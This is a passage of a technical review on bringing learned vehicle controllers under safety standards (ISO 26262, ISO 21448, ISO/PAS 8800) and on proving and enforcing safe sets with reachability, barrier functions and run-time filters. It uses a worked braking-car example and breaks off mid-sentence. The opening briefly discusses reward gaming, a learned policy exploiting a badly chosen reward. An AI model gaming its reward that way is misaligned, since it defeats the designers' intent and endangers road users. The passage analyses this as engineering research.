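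Salay and colleagues concluded that hazards from reward gaming fit within the existing guidelines of ISO 26262, because engineers can trace them to a fault in the reward function. On this reading, a badly chosen reward is a design error, much like a wrong requirement in a conventional program. However, this classification doesn't help an engineer find the fault before the policy exploits it.

A driver who overestimates the automation may become complacent, stop watching the road and, over the years, lose the skill to step in. ISO 26262 already requires developers to deal with foreseeable misuse, but Salay and colleagues thought this was too simple, since a driver's abilities can decline without any misuse or malfunction. They recommended broadening the definition of hazard to include harm from the way people and vehicles interact.

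A learned component can have faults that a program cannot, for instance in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set. These faults still cause the usual software failure, a wrong output for some input. Salay and colleagues therefore saw no need for a new kind of failure analysis, only for tools that look for faults in training.

### Training data in place of a specification

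The left side of the V depends on engineers specifying each component completely and checking each refinement against the level above. A training set cannot replace that specification because it contains a finite number of examples, which may not represent conditions on the road, while a specification covers every input it applies to. Training is not a form of verification either, because it adjusts the network to fit the examples.

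For some functions a complete specification may be impossible. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of defining a pedestrian in a camera image. Being under eight feet tall is close to a necessary condition, but many other objects meet it. Having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head in a standing posture is close to a sufficient condition, but it excludes a person in a wheelchair. It also relies on the terms "leg" and "torso", which are just as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian".

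They propose that developers write the strongest partial specification they can, together with requirements for the data. A partial specification allows at least one output for every legal input, whereas a complete one allows exactly one. A partial specification can also state that certain changes to the input, such as adding snow to a picture of a pedestrian, must not change the output.

The trajectory constraint in the braking example translates into a partial specification of the controller. As long as the car is moving towards the obstacle,

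$$-x \le \frac{v^2}{10} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \pi(x, v) = -5\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

When the distance left is no more than the stopping distance, the controller must brake fully. In all other states, it may choose any acceleration it is capable of. A real rule would add an allowance for delays and slippery roads. The network that always outputs zero violates this rule at $x = -3.6$ m and 6 m/s, and a tester can detect this violation without simulating a collision.

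Salay and Czarnecki also propose a decision gate at the start of software development. If a programmed component can acceptably implement a safety requirement, the developer may not use machine learning for it. In their examples, sensors and signal processing can detect obstacles within 10 metres, but detecting pedestrians within 10 metres needs learning. Under this proposal, the braking rule would have to be programmed, because it is a single line of code. The network would make only the choices that the rule leaves open, roughly as it does with a safety filter.

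### How many of the standard's methods remain

The 2017 paper counts 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to single units and the rest to the architecture. Salay and colleagues sorted the unit-level techniques into three groups:

- Some work unchanged, such as testing at the boundaries of the input range, which treats the component as a black box. Fault injection also works, since testers can break links in a network or change its weights at random.
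- Some need adapting. Reviewers cannot walk through a neural network line by line as they would a program.
- About 40 per cent do not apply at all. A rule against using one variable name for two purposes has no counterpart in a network.

Forty per cent of 34 is about 14 techniques. The standard highly recommends many of the remaining techniques, but mostly at the lower ASILs, so they help least where the risk is highest. Salay and colleagues suggested rewriting the requirements in terms of their intent. For example, the rule about variable names exists to make code clearer, so the standard could require accepted ways of increasing clarity without specifying which ones.

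The 2018 report counts 83 methods and weights them. For each ASIL $q$, the score is

$$S(q) = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\, R(m,q)}{\sum_m R(m,q)},$$

where the sum runs over all methods of one type, such as testing. $C(m)$ is 1 if method $m$ remains applicable and 0 if not. $R(m,q)$ is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that ASIL and 1 if it recommends it.

The standard's table of error-handling mechanisms illustrates how the weights work, although Salay and Czarnecki did not score that table. At ASIL D, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation and independent parallel redundancy, and recommends static recovery and error-correcting codes. A component that could use only degradation and redundancy would score $(2+2)/6$, or 0.67. At ASIL A, the standard recommends every mechanism except redundancy, for which it makes no recommendation, so the same component would score $1/3$.

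Salay and Czarnecki calculated the score for two conditions and averaged it over the four ASILs:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The scores hardly differ between ASILs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.03.

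A neural network without a specification lacks both a specification and an implementation that someone can understand, and the report gives no score for that case. Lacking both cannot make more methods applicable than lacking one, so the scores can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. If the developer supplies a specification, the testing score rises to 0.97, but the verification score still cannot exceed 0.26. A trajectory specification could therefore make most of the standard's testing methods applicable to a learned controller, but not most of its verification methods, since those depend on someone understanding the implementation.

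Even the gain in testing is probably smaller than 0.97 suggests. A trajectory constraint applies to the whole car, so someone must first translate it into a requirement on the network, as in the braking rule. That requirement is only a partial specification, and Salay and Czarnecki note that requirements-based tests cover only what the partial specification covers. For example, a tester cannot use the braking rule to check the network in states where the car still has room to stop.

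The figure for verification, 0.26, could be higher. Of the eight methods that Part 6 lists for verifying a software unit, walk-through and inspection need a human reader. Salay and Czarnecki name possible substitutes for most of the others. A solver can check stated properties of a network, a search program can look for inputs that produce a wrong output, and another tool can translate the network into a form that existing analysis software accepts. In 2018 they considered much of this immature. Their report doesn't give the judgement for each method, so a reader cannot tell which of these substitutes the figure already includes.

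ISO 26262's requirement that unit tests demonstrate the specified functionality would be difficult to meet even with perfect tools. Salay and Czarnecki take it to mean that every failure on the test set is serious, at every ASIL. The allowance for random hardware faults does not apply, because developers can remove every software error they know about. Braking correctly in 9,999 of 10,000 test states would be an excellent result for a network in machine learning, but under this reading developers still have to deal with the one failure. Salay and Czarnecki would also have developers check why each test passed, in case the network got the right answer from an irrelevant feature.

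All these figures are the researchers' own judgements about the 2011 edition, which ISO has since replaced. The 2018 report concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, although the researchers expected many of the findings to carry over to other kinds. A policy that learns by trial and error generates its data as it goes, so requirements for a fixed data set would need reworking. The 40 per cent figure can't be compared with the scores, because it covers unit-level techniques of every type. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) repeat it in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, but they took it from the 2017 paper rather than measuring it again.

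### Learning the whole task at once

These assessments assume that engineers design the software's architecture and use learning only inside individual components. In end-to-end learning, a single network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, without separate components for finding the lane or planning a path.

Salay and colleagues argue that end-to-end learning conflicts with ISO 26262 at a basic level. The standard describes software as a hierarchy of components that people can understand and test one at a time, and it limits the size of each component. An analyst might find something like a lane detector inside a trained network, but it emerged during training, and retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. A safety assessment of it would therefore not carry over to the next version. End-to-end learning can also need exponentially more training data than a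 system with a programmed architecture.

They recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning. In their conclusion they are stricter and would allow machine learning only at the component level. The braking controller would meet either criterion, since it receives position and speed from other software and outputs one acceleration, but some production driving systems would not.

### Objections from control design

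Schildbach's paper covers both learned controllers and controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step. It collects nine objections to applying ISO 26262 to automated vehicles. One objection, which is close to the Waterloo findings, is that the standard's process starts with safety goals, but these are hard to enforce or verify in advance when a controller's behaviour depends on its training or on many tuned parameters.

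Several other findings concern the tools, hardware and development process around the controller. Developers of automated vehicles rely on open-source tools and libraries that were not developed to ISO 26262. Their hardware is orders of magnitude more powerful than that of older control systems, which makes some of the standard's detailed hardware analyses impractical. They also prefer agile development, whose short cycles are awkward to fit into the standard's V-model. And the item definition has to cover so many roads, weather conditions and road users that the number of requirements becomes extremely large.

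When several programs share a control unit, as on a centralised computer, the developer must build all of them to the highest ASIL among them unless they are free from interference. Freedom from interference requires separate memory for each partition, a watchdog that preserves the order and timing of tasks, and protected communication between control units. If the braking network shared a computer with an ASIL D supervisor without these protections, the network and its libraries would also have to meet ASIL D.

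ISO 26262 also allows ASIL decomposition, which lowers the level for redundant elements. Each element must be able to meet the requirement alone, and the elements must be sufficiently independent. It would be hard to show that a network and a supervisor are independent if both depend on one radar, because both would fail if the radar missed an obstacle.

Schildbach expected later documents to answer some of his objections. The second edition would treat availability as a property of a system, which matters for vehicles that cannot simply switch off after a fault, and its more abstract requirements would suit agile development better. A companion standard would cover hazards that arise without a malfunction. He also expected that restricting a vehicle to well-defined environments would shorten the list of requirements.

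He saw no such remedy for validating learned controllers. Brute-force road testing takes enormous effort, and strictly speaking the developer may not change the system during the testing. He also considered the failure rates in ISO 26262 too high for the public to accept in automated vehicles. Systems developed under the standard do far better than those rates in practice, so meeting the target on paper would be a weak argument for safety.

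### How the newer documents divide the work

ISO and its partners have since published several documents relevant to learned controllers. The table applies each one to the braking car as an illustration.

| Document | Subject | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262:2018 | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems | A broken cable cuts off the radar |
| ISO 21448:2022 (SOTIF) | Hazards from insufficient performance or foreseeable misuse, without a fault | The radar works, but heavy rain hides the obstacle |
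| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | General guidance on the risks of AI in safety functions | The team considers how the network will cope with conditions that differ from training |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | The team sets a requirement for performance in rain and collects data to match |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Safety of automated driving systems as a whole | The team decides how the complete vehicle should respond when rain becomes too heavy |

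ISO 21448 fills the largest gap. According to Mohseni and colleagues, developers using it look for scenarios in which the system is unsafe, including ones unknown at the start, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It treats a learned model as a black box and suggests improving its performance and robustness, so it has no counterpart to the methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262. Salay and Czarnecki had already noted that the draft covered hazards and whole-vehicle testing but set no requirements for developing the software.

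The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is unclear for a trained network. Salay and colleagues count a bad reward function or training set as a fault, which places the resulting hazard under ISO 26262. Mohseni and colleagues hold that ISO 26262 cannot account for a component that fails because it does not comprehend its surroundings. The braking network that does not respond to the obstacle fits both descriptions. A developer who applies only one of the standards could assume the other covers the problem and leave it unsolved.

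*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen. A driver-assistance feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, and a perception network helps to determine whether the car is on one. If the network mistakes a similar road next to the motorway for the motorway itself, the system may offer the feature there, and the car could then leave its lane and hit something.

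In the HARA, this event has severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2. These sum to 6, which gives a rating of QM. ISO 21448 has no such cut-off based on exposure. Severity and controllability are both above zero, so the developer has to assess the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues then assume that this risk is too high, so their example demonstrates the procedure and is not evidence about a real product. It does show that a QM rating does not rule out SOTIF hazards.

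ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the most general of the newer documents and is not specific to vehicles. As a technical report, it gives developers information but sets no requirements that they could claim to meet. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, cite it for a list of properties to consider in automotive camera perception, including how far developers can specify the task and how well the network generalises. They would like the list to be more closely tied to the technical behaviour of networks.

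### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* is a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers both malfunctioning behaviour of AI in vehicles, which ISO 26262 addresses, and insufficient performance, which ISO 21448 addresses. It does not replace either standard, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes it as tailoring and extending both for AI elements.

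In Abbaspour and colleagues' summary, the developer first argues why the AI system will be safe and derives safety requirements for it. Each safety requirement must link to data requirements, and each data requirement must link back, so that a reviewer can see which examples support which claim. The developer analyses possible errors and their causes, then tests the AI system alone and as part of the larger system. Monitoring continues after release, and a modified AI system needs new approval before returning to operation. This process suits a network retrained every few months better than the proven-in-use argument does, though each new version still takes work.

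For the motorway feature, Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine requirements. The network's accuracy must not fall by 1 per cent or more when satellite positioning is off by 5 metres. It must classify the road correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. At least five times a second, the system must compute its confidence that the car is on a permitted road. If that confidence falls below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and start slowing the car within a tenth of a second.

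These requirements are concrete enough to test, which is an improvement on "the network shall recognise motorways", but they leave the developer much to settle. At five classifications a second, the network makes 180,000 in ten hours. A 1 per cent error rate would allow 1,800 errors in that time, but the second half of the same requirement permits only one. Both limits can hold only if the stricter one governs or if the two halves count errors differently. Abbaspour and colleagues present these numbers as a proof of concept. They would adjust them by comparing the risk measured in tests with an overall target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and raising the confidence threshold if the risk is too high.

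Raising the threshold helps only if the network tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Mohseni and colleagues warn that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, especially when conditions differ from those in training. One way to get a better estimate of confidence is to run the network many times with random parts switched off and see how much its answers vary. One steering network they cite needed 128 runs for each estimate, and a braking system may not have time for that many.

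According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the data requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 apply to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning. That list omits reinforcement learning, so developers of policies trained by trial and error would have to decide for themselves what counts as the data set. The mitigation measures that Pavlitska and colleagues mention (redundancy, robustness testing and artificially extended training data) can reduce or contain errors, but they don't make a network readable for an inspection. ISO may reorganise ISO/PAS 8800, since its February 2026 list *New work items* contains a proposal for an ISO/PAS 8800-1 on definitions and concepts.

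### The third edition of ISO 26262

The third edition of ISO 26262 is still at an early stage. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1: Vocabulary* was a second working draft when its comment period closed on 3 March 2026. ISO also lists Part 7, on production and operation, as a second working draft. Working drafts are followed by a committee draft and a draft international standard, each with its own round of comments or votes. The revision of Part 6, where most of the problems with machine learning lie, started on 21 October 2024, according to *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, a project page of DIN, the German standards institute.

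The public project pages contain dates and scope statements but no clauses on machine learning. The most specific public account comes from UL, a certification company, which expected the new edition to tailor Part 6 to machine learning, extend an annex on configuration and add guidelines for handling training data. UL also expected ISO to align the edition with ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083. It published this account in January 2024, nine months before the date DIN gives for the start of work on Part 6, so the account is a forecast and only weak evidence of what the drafts contain. UL's earliest release date of 2027 looks optimistic, since the standard was still in working drafts in March 2026.

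The scope statement in the draft of Part 1 still covers hazards "caused by malfunctioning behaviour of safety-related E/E systems", with a note that other safety standards can complement the series. If that wording stays, the third edition may include guidance on building and testing a learned component, but hazards that arise without a malfunction will still fall under ISO 21448.

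## Proofs that trajectories stay in a safe set

Even if a network passes every test of the braking rule, we still need an argument that the rule prevents collisions. Checking that the margin is positive at each moment isn't enough, because the car may already be moving too fast to stop in time. At $x = -3$ m and 6 m/s, the example car has a margin of 3 m but needs 3.6 m to stop. If it brakes fully from that instant, it still reaches the obstacle 0.71 seconds later at 2.4 m/s. A proof has to identify the states from which a collision is unavoidable and show that the controlled car never enters one.

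### Invariant sets and the largest safe set

A set of states is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it for all time. This definition assumes a fixed controller. When engineers can still choose the controller, they look for a controlled invariant set, which is a set that some controller can keep the system in forever if it starts there. A safe set is a controlled invariant set that lies inside the constraint set $\mathcal{K}$.

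A system can have many safe sets. The states in which the car stands still in front of the obstacle form one, but a car confined to it cannot drive. The largest safe set is the viability kernel, which contains every state from which some choice of actions keeps the system in $\mathcal{K}$. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) defines the kernel for a limited time and equates the kernel for unlimited time with the largest controlled invariant set. From any state outside the kernel, the system fails within a finite time whatever the controller does. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) uses this property to judge a robot's mechanical design before anyone has designed its controller.

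For the braking car, the kernel follows from the stopping distance. A car moving forwards can stop in time if that distance is at most $-x$, so the relevant function is the distance margin minus the stopping distance:

$$h(x, v) = -x - \frac{v^2}{2 \cdot 5}.$$

For a car moving forwards, $h$ is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. It is 4.4 m at the start and −0.6 m in the doomed state. Full braking keeps the gap from becoming negative for every car with $h \ge 0$. No controller can do this for a forward-moving car with $h < 0$, because weaker braking would take the car further.

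A car backing away from the obstacle needs no stopping distance, so for $v \le 0$ the kernel contains every state with $x \le 0$. But the formula gives $-2.6$ m for a car reversing at 6 m/s from $x = -1$ m. The set $h \ge 0$ is therefore safe but slightly smaller than the kernel.

### Nagumo's theorem

Nagumo published the standard test for forward invariance in 1942. It applies to a system $\dot{s} = f(s)$ whose controller is already part of $f$. As *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) states it, the system must have exactly one solution from each starting state, and the set $S$ must be closed, which means that it includes its boundary. Then $S$ is forward invariant if and only if

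$$f(s) \in T_S(s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ on the boundary of } S.$$

Here $T_S(s)$ is the tangent cone, roughly the set of directions that point from $s$ into $S$ or along its boundary. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) gives this geometric interpretation. A trajectory is continuous, so it can leave $S$ only by crossing the boundary, and it cannot cross if the velocity everywhere on the boundary points inwards or along it. In the interior, the velocity can have any direction.

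If solutions are not unique, a trajectory can leave the set even when the tangent condition holds. For the system $\dot{x} = 3x^{2/3}$ and the set $x \le 0$, the velocity at the boundary $x = 0$ is zero, so the tangent condition holds. A trajectory starting there can stay at zero, but it can also follow $x = t^3$, which leaves the set immediately. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) compares versions of the theorem that relax the conditions on uniqueness, tangency or the smoothness of the boundary.

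If a smooth function $h$ defines the set as $h \ge 0$, and its gradient is not zero on the boundary, the tangent condition becomes $\dot{h} \ge 0$ wherever $h = 0$. For the car,

$$\dot{h} = -v - \frac{v}{5}\,a = -v\left(1 + \frac{a}{5}\right).$$

Full braking, $a = -5$ m/s², gives $\dot{h} = 0$, so the car moves along the boundary of the safe set and comes to rest at the obstacle. Braking at 4 m/s² gives $\dot{h} = -0.2v$, and the network that outputs zero gives $\dot{h} = -v$, so a moving car leaves the set in both cases. The braking rule requires full braking on the boundary because no other action keeps a forward-moving car in the set. A controller that switches abruptly to full braking makes $f$ jump at the boundary, so it strictly needs one of the extended versions of the theorem. In this example, the stopping-distance argument also covers it.

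With disturbances, the condition must hold for every velocity a disturbance can produce, as *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) sets out. If the road may limit braking to 3 m/s², braking fully on the boundary of the old set can give $\dot{h} = -0.4v$, and the proof fails. The engineer must instead use the smaller set $-x - v^2/6 \ge 0$, which still contains the starting state with 2 m to spare.

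This smaller set also leaves some margin on a dry road. With braking at 5 m/s², the new function rises at $0.67v$ on the set's boundary, so the trajectory stays in the set even if the brakes are a little weaker than expected. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) proves a similar general result, that a set meeting a stricter tangent condition stays invariant under small additive changes in the dynamics.

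### Computing the largest safe set as a game

Few systems have a stopping-distance formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set for a general $f$ by solving a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent who picks the worst-case disturbances. The value function $V(s)$ is the smallest margin along the trajectory from $s$ when both play optimally.

The computation runs backwards from a final time. In discrete steps, as Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, write it,

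$$V_N(s) = l(s), \qquad V_k(s) = \min\Big(l(s),\ \max_{a} \min_{d}\, V_{k+1}(s')\Big),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ under action $a$ and disturbance $d$. At the last step, no future remains and the value is the current margin. One step earlier, the controller picks the action with the best next value, assuming the worst disturbance for each action. The current margin caps the result, because a good future cannot undo a violation that is happening now.

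In continuous time, the recursion becomes a differential equation, which Fisac and colleagues give as

$$\min\Big\{\, l(s) - V(s,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{a}\min_{d}\, \nabla V \cdot f(s,a,d) \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(s,T) = l(s).$$

At each state, at least one of the two terms is zero. If the first is zero, the worst moment is now. Otherwise the worst moment comes later, and the value stays constant while both sides play optimally.

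For the braking car without disturbances, the best action is full braking, and the values for different time horizons are easy to work out:

| Time horizon | Start: 8 m away, 6 m/s | Doomed state: 3 m away, 6 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 8.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 5.6 m | 0.6 m |
| 1.0 s | 4.5 m | −0.5 m |
| 1.2 s | 4.4 m | −0.6 m |
| 2.0 s | 4.4 m | −0.6 m |

With a horizon of half a second, the doomed state still looks safe, so too short a horizon makes the safe set too large. The values stay equal to $h$ from 1.2 seconds onward, when the car has stopped.

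Once the values have settled, the states with $V \ge 0$ form the largest safe set. From any of these states, the controller can keep the margin at or above zero under every allowed disturbance. From a state with $V < 0$, allowed disturbances can force a violation, so no set that is safe under them can contain that state.

Fisac and colleagues also prove that a controller can hold the system inside the region $V \ge c$ for any $c \ge 0$. The disturbance bound then only has to be correct on the surface $V = c$. If the bound is wrong close to the obstacle but right everywhere on the surface $V = 1$ m, the car can still stay in the region $V \ge 1$ m.

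The game simplifies when the controller is fixed and nothing disturbs the system. One simulated run from a state then gives its value, because there is nothing left to optimise (Vats, Xia and Figueroa, 2026, *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*). Vats, Xia and Figueroa prove that the states with non-negative values form the largest forward-invariant set for that controller. Their motion policies converge to an obstacle-free target within a known time, so a finite run is enough. They tested the method on a seven-joint robot arm. For the network that always outputs zero, the safe set contains only states where the car is standing still or reversing, because every car that moves forwards eventually hits the obstacle.

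For the full game, the usual solver stores $V$ at the points of a grid, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, used 81 points per variable for a system with three variables, or about 530,000 points in total. At the same spacing, six variables would need about 280 billion points and thirteen would need about $6 \times 10^{24}$. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports that grid solvers are typically practical only for fewer than six variables.

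A grid can also give wrong answers within that limit. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), existing algorithms for the viability kernel are guaranteed correct only as the grid spacing approaches zero, and on a finite grid they may label unsafe states safe. The paper's method overestimates the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, whatever the grid resolution, so it errs only by labeling safe states unsafe.

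### The barrier condition

Nagumo's condition puts no limit on the controller until the state reaches the boundary, where the car may have to brake as hard as it can with no time to spare. A barrier function $h$ has to satisfy a condition that also applies inside the set:

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. On the boundary this is Nagumo's condition again. Further inside, $h$ may fall, but only at a limited rate. With the simple choice $\alpha(h) = kh$, it cannot fall faster than an exponential decay, which never reaches zero.

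The constant $k$ determines how early the controller must react. At the start of the example, $h = 4.4$ m and $v = 6$ m/s. With $k = 1$ per second, the condition requires braking of at least 1.33 m/s² immediately. With $k = 2$ per second, the car may coast until $h$ falls to 3 m, which takes 0.23 seconds, and after that the required braking increases gradually.

A controller can check the condition at run time from the current state alone, without simulating the future. The set $h \ge 0$ can be smaller than the viability kernel, as long as some available action satisfies the condition at each state in the set.

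Finding such a function is the difficult part. The distance $-x$ does not work because its rate of change, $-v$, does not contain the action. At 3 m and 6 m/s with $k = 1$, the condition would require $-6 \ge -3$, which no amount of braking can satisfy. The function $-x - v^2/12$ fails because it assumes the brakes achieve 6 m/s², although it looks as plausible as the correct one. With the real brakes, it decreases at a rate of $v/6$ where it equals zero, even under full braking.

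Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) also note, in *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates*, that a computer can often check a proposed barrier function efficiently, but finding one is much harder. They trained a neural network to propose candidates during simulated driving. The share of successful attempts rose from 78 to 99 per cent, but the network needed ten hours of training beforehand.

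*Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* handles limited actuators another way, by shrinking the constraint set in stages until the controller can make the remaining set invariant. The Hamilton-Jacobi value function is also a candidate, since it accounts for the limits on actions from the start, but computing it brings back the computational burden of the grid.

### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

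The proofs so far hold for every disturbance within a bound, for an unlimited time. They are of little use when no sensible bound exists. If road grip followed a normal distribution, for instance, a proof would have to cover a road with no grip at all, and the largest safe set would contain no states in which the car is moving forwards.

A probabilistic guarantee limits the chance of a violation instead. The recursion from Schmid and Lygeros computes this chance exactly but becomes intractable with many state variables, so researchers look for a function that bounds it. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, review the usual conditions. In the simplest case, the function $B$ is never negative, is at least 1 in every violating state, and rises on average by at most $\beta$ per step:

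$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(s_{k+1}) \mid s_k = s\big] \le B(s) + \beta \quad \text{for } s \in \mathcal{K}.$$

The probability of a violation within $N$ steps is then at most $B(s_0) + N\beta$. Suppose $B(s_0) = 0.001$, $\beta = 10^{-6}$ and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. The bound is 3.7 per cent after one hour and about 36 per cent after ten. After 28 hours it exceeds 100 per cent and is uninformative. The true probability may be much lower. Chen and colleagues found that the usual conditions are stricter than necessary in states that already violate the constraint, and relaxing them gave tighter bounds in two numerical examples.

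Fisac and colleagues combine worst-case and probabilistic guarantees. They measure how far a robot's motion departs from the model, fit a statistical model to these differences, and use its confidence intervals as the disturbance bound in the worst-case game. The proof is as reliable as those intervals. A worst-case proof matches a "shall not" safety goal more closely than a probabilistic one does, but someone still has to estimate how often real conditions fall outside its bound.

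### Larger systems

Most current work replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and returns its approximate value. DeepReach, an established method, trains the network until it nearly satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states. Training penalizes errors in both directions equally, so the network may classify a state where failure is unavoidable as safe about as readily as it classifies a safe state as unsafe.

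ConDR, the method of Givens and colleagues, biases its errors towards caution. It trains the network on a slightly stricter equation, whose exact solution never exceeds the true value and is lower by at most a chosen constant times the time horizon. The network's output also cannot exceed the current margin, because the network only learns an amount to subtract from that margin. In the braking example, that amount would be $v^2/10$. Derajić uses the same subtraction, which keeps known obstacles out of the predicted safe set however inaccurate the network is. The network can still classify a state as safe when the car has not reached the obstacle but can no longer avoid hitting it.

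Givens and colleagues tested both methods by letting the learned values decide when to override a simple controller. Collision rates were:

| System | State variables | Starting states | No override | DeepReach | ConDR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two aircraft, relative positions | 3 | known to be safe | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Two aircraft, absolute positions | 6 | known to be safe | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
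| Three vehicles | 9 | not verified | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor near a cylinder | 13 | not verified | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

In the two aircraft tests, the opponent was a pursuer that had learned to cause collisions. Every starting state was safe, so an exact value function should have prevented practically all collisions. The two tests describe the same encounter in different coordinates, so ConDR's much higher collision rate with six variables suggests that the larger state space makes learning harder even when the physical problem stays the same. Nobody could compute the true safe set for the other two systems, so some of their collisions may have been unavoidable.

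The theorem about ConDR applies to the exact solution, which a trained network only approximates. Givens and colleagues therefore estimated the remaining error from 200,000 sampled states and times. Their bound holds, with 99.9 per cent confidence, on 99 per cent of the sampled region, but they do not present it as a formal certificate.

Feng and colleagues use the discrete recursion again and train a separate network for each successive stretch of time, starting from the last. For a quadrotor with 13 state variables that had to fly through a gate, they verified a safe region covering 3.65 per cent of the state space. That share is small, but in this task gravity makes failure unavoidable from most randomly chosen states, and neither of the two methods they compared theirs with produced a region that passed verification. "Verified" again means this statistically, with at most 1 per cent violations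 at very high confidence.

In their largest test, a network of simple connected units with 80 state variables had to reach a target. The network's structure gives an exact solution for comparison. The learned function wrongly predicted success for about 2 per cent of the states that fail. The method can therefore run at that size, but a system that splits into simple parts is easier than a car in traffic.

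New obstacle layouts add a further difficulty because they change the value function. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tests a quadrotor with ten state variables in rooms with different layouts of spherical obstacles. With the paper's method, the quadrotor collided in 0.004 to 0.16 per cent of runs, compared with 0.10 to 13.2 per cent for DeepReach networks trained separately for each room. The method recovered 99.5 per cent of the reference safe set with sparse obstacles, but only 79 per cent with dense ones, because many spheres merged into shapes larger than any in the training data.

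Derajić avoids the grid by searching a tree of possible actions. In many systems the action enters the equations of motion linearly, so the best action is always at an extreme. For the car, the search has to try only full braking and full acceleration at each step. The search produces training data for networks with up to 13 state variables. Derajić calls these networks barrier candidates because the training does not prove that they satisfy the barrier condition.

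### What a proof covers

A proof of invariance applies to the model's equations of motion. The braking car's model has one stationary obstacle and brakes that respond instantly. If the brakes took 0.05 seconds to respond, a car moving at 6 m/s would travel 0.3 m before slowing, so a car that started braking exactly on the boundary would hit the obstacle. To use the proof in a safety case, the developer would also have to show that the real brakes achieve 5 m/s² in all conditions in which the car may drive.

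The disturbance bound can also fail. Fisac and colleagues let a small quadrotor learn to fly up and down near the ground, then turned on a fan it had not encountered before. The wind was outside the disturbance model, and the computed safety policy alone could not reliably keep the quadrotor from hitting the ground. When the controller also compared the measured disturbance with the bound during flight, it detected the mismatch and moved the quadrotor away from the uncertain region.

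Road traffic makes such mismatches hard to rule out. Hess and colleagues call it an open environment, in which nobody anticipated some of the scenarios, objects and events during design. A developer can reduce the number of surprises by restricting the operational design domain, but the proof does not show that the list of conditions is complete.

The controller also needs accurate measurements of the state. Suppose the car is 3.3 m from the obstacle at 6 m/s and its sensors report 5.5 m/s. The computed value of $h$ is then 0.3 m, which indicates that the car is safe, but the true value is −0.3 m and the car can no longer stop before the obstacle. Including a known maximum sensor error in the disturbance bound would cover this case, but not an obstacle that the sensors miss altogether. A car in traffic also has many state variables, and its state is only partly observable. Kushwaha and Biron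 (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, name both properties as the main obstacles to using these methods more widely.

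## Enforcing the constraint while the controller runs

The proof for the braking car assumes that the car brakes fully once it reaches the boundary of the safe set, but nothing in a network's training guarantees that it will. Engineers can add this behaviour with a safety filter, a run-time component between the controller and the actuators that passes safe actions through and changes or replaces unsafe ones. The safety argument then depends on the filter, its model of the car and its measurements, rather than on the network's internal workings.

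### Simplex and the switching filter

These filters descend from the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists its parts as an unverified complex controller, a simpler verified safety controller, a monitor that watches for imminent violations, and a switch between the two controllers. Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, follows this pattern. Its safety controller performs a single fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

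*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switch as a rule. With $s'$ for the state that the model predicts one time step ahead under the controller's action, $\Omega$ for the safe set and $\pi_b$ for the backup controller,

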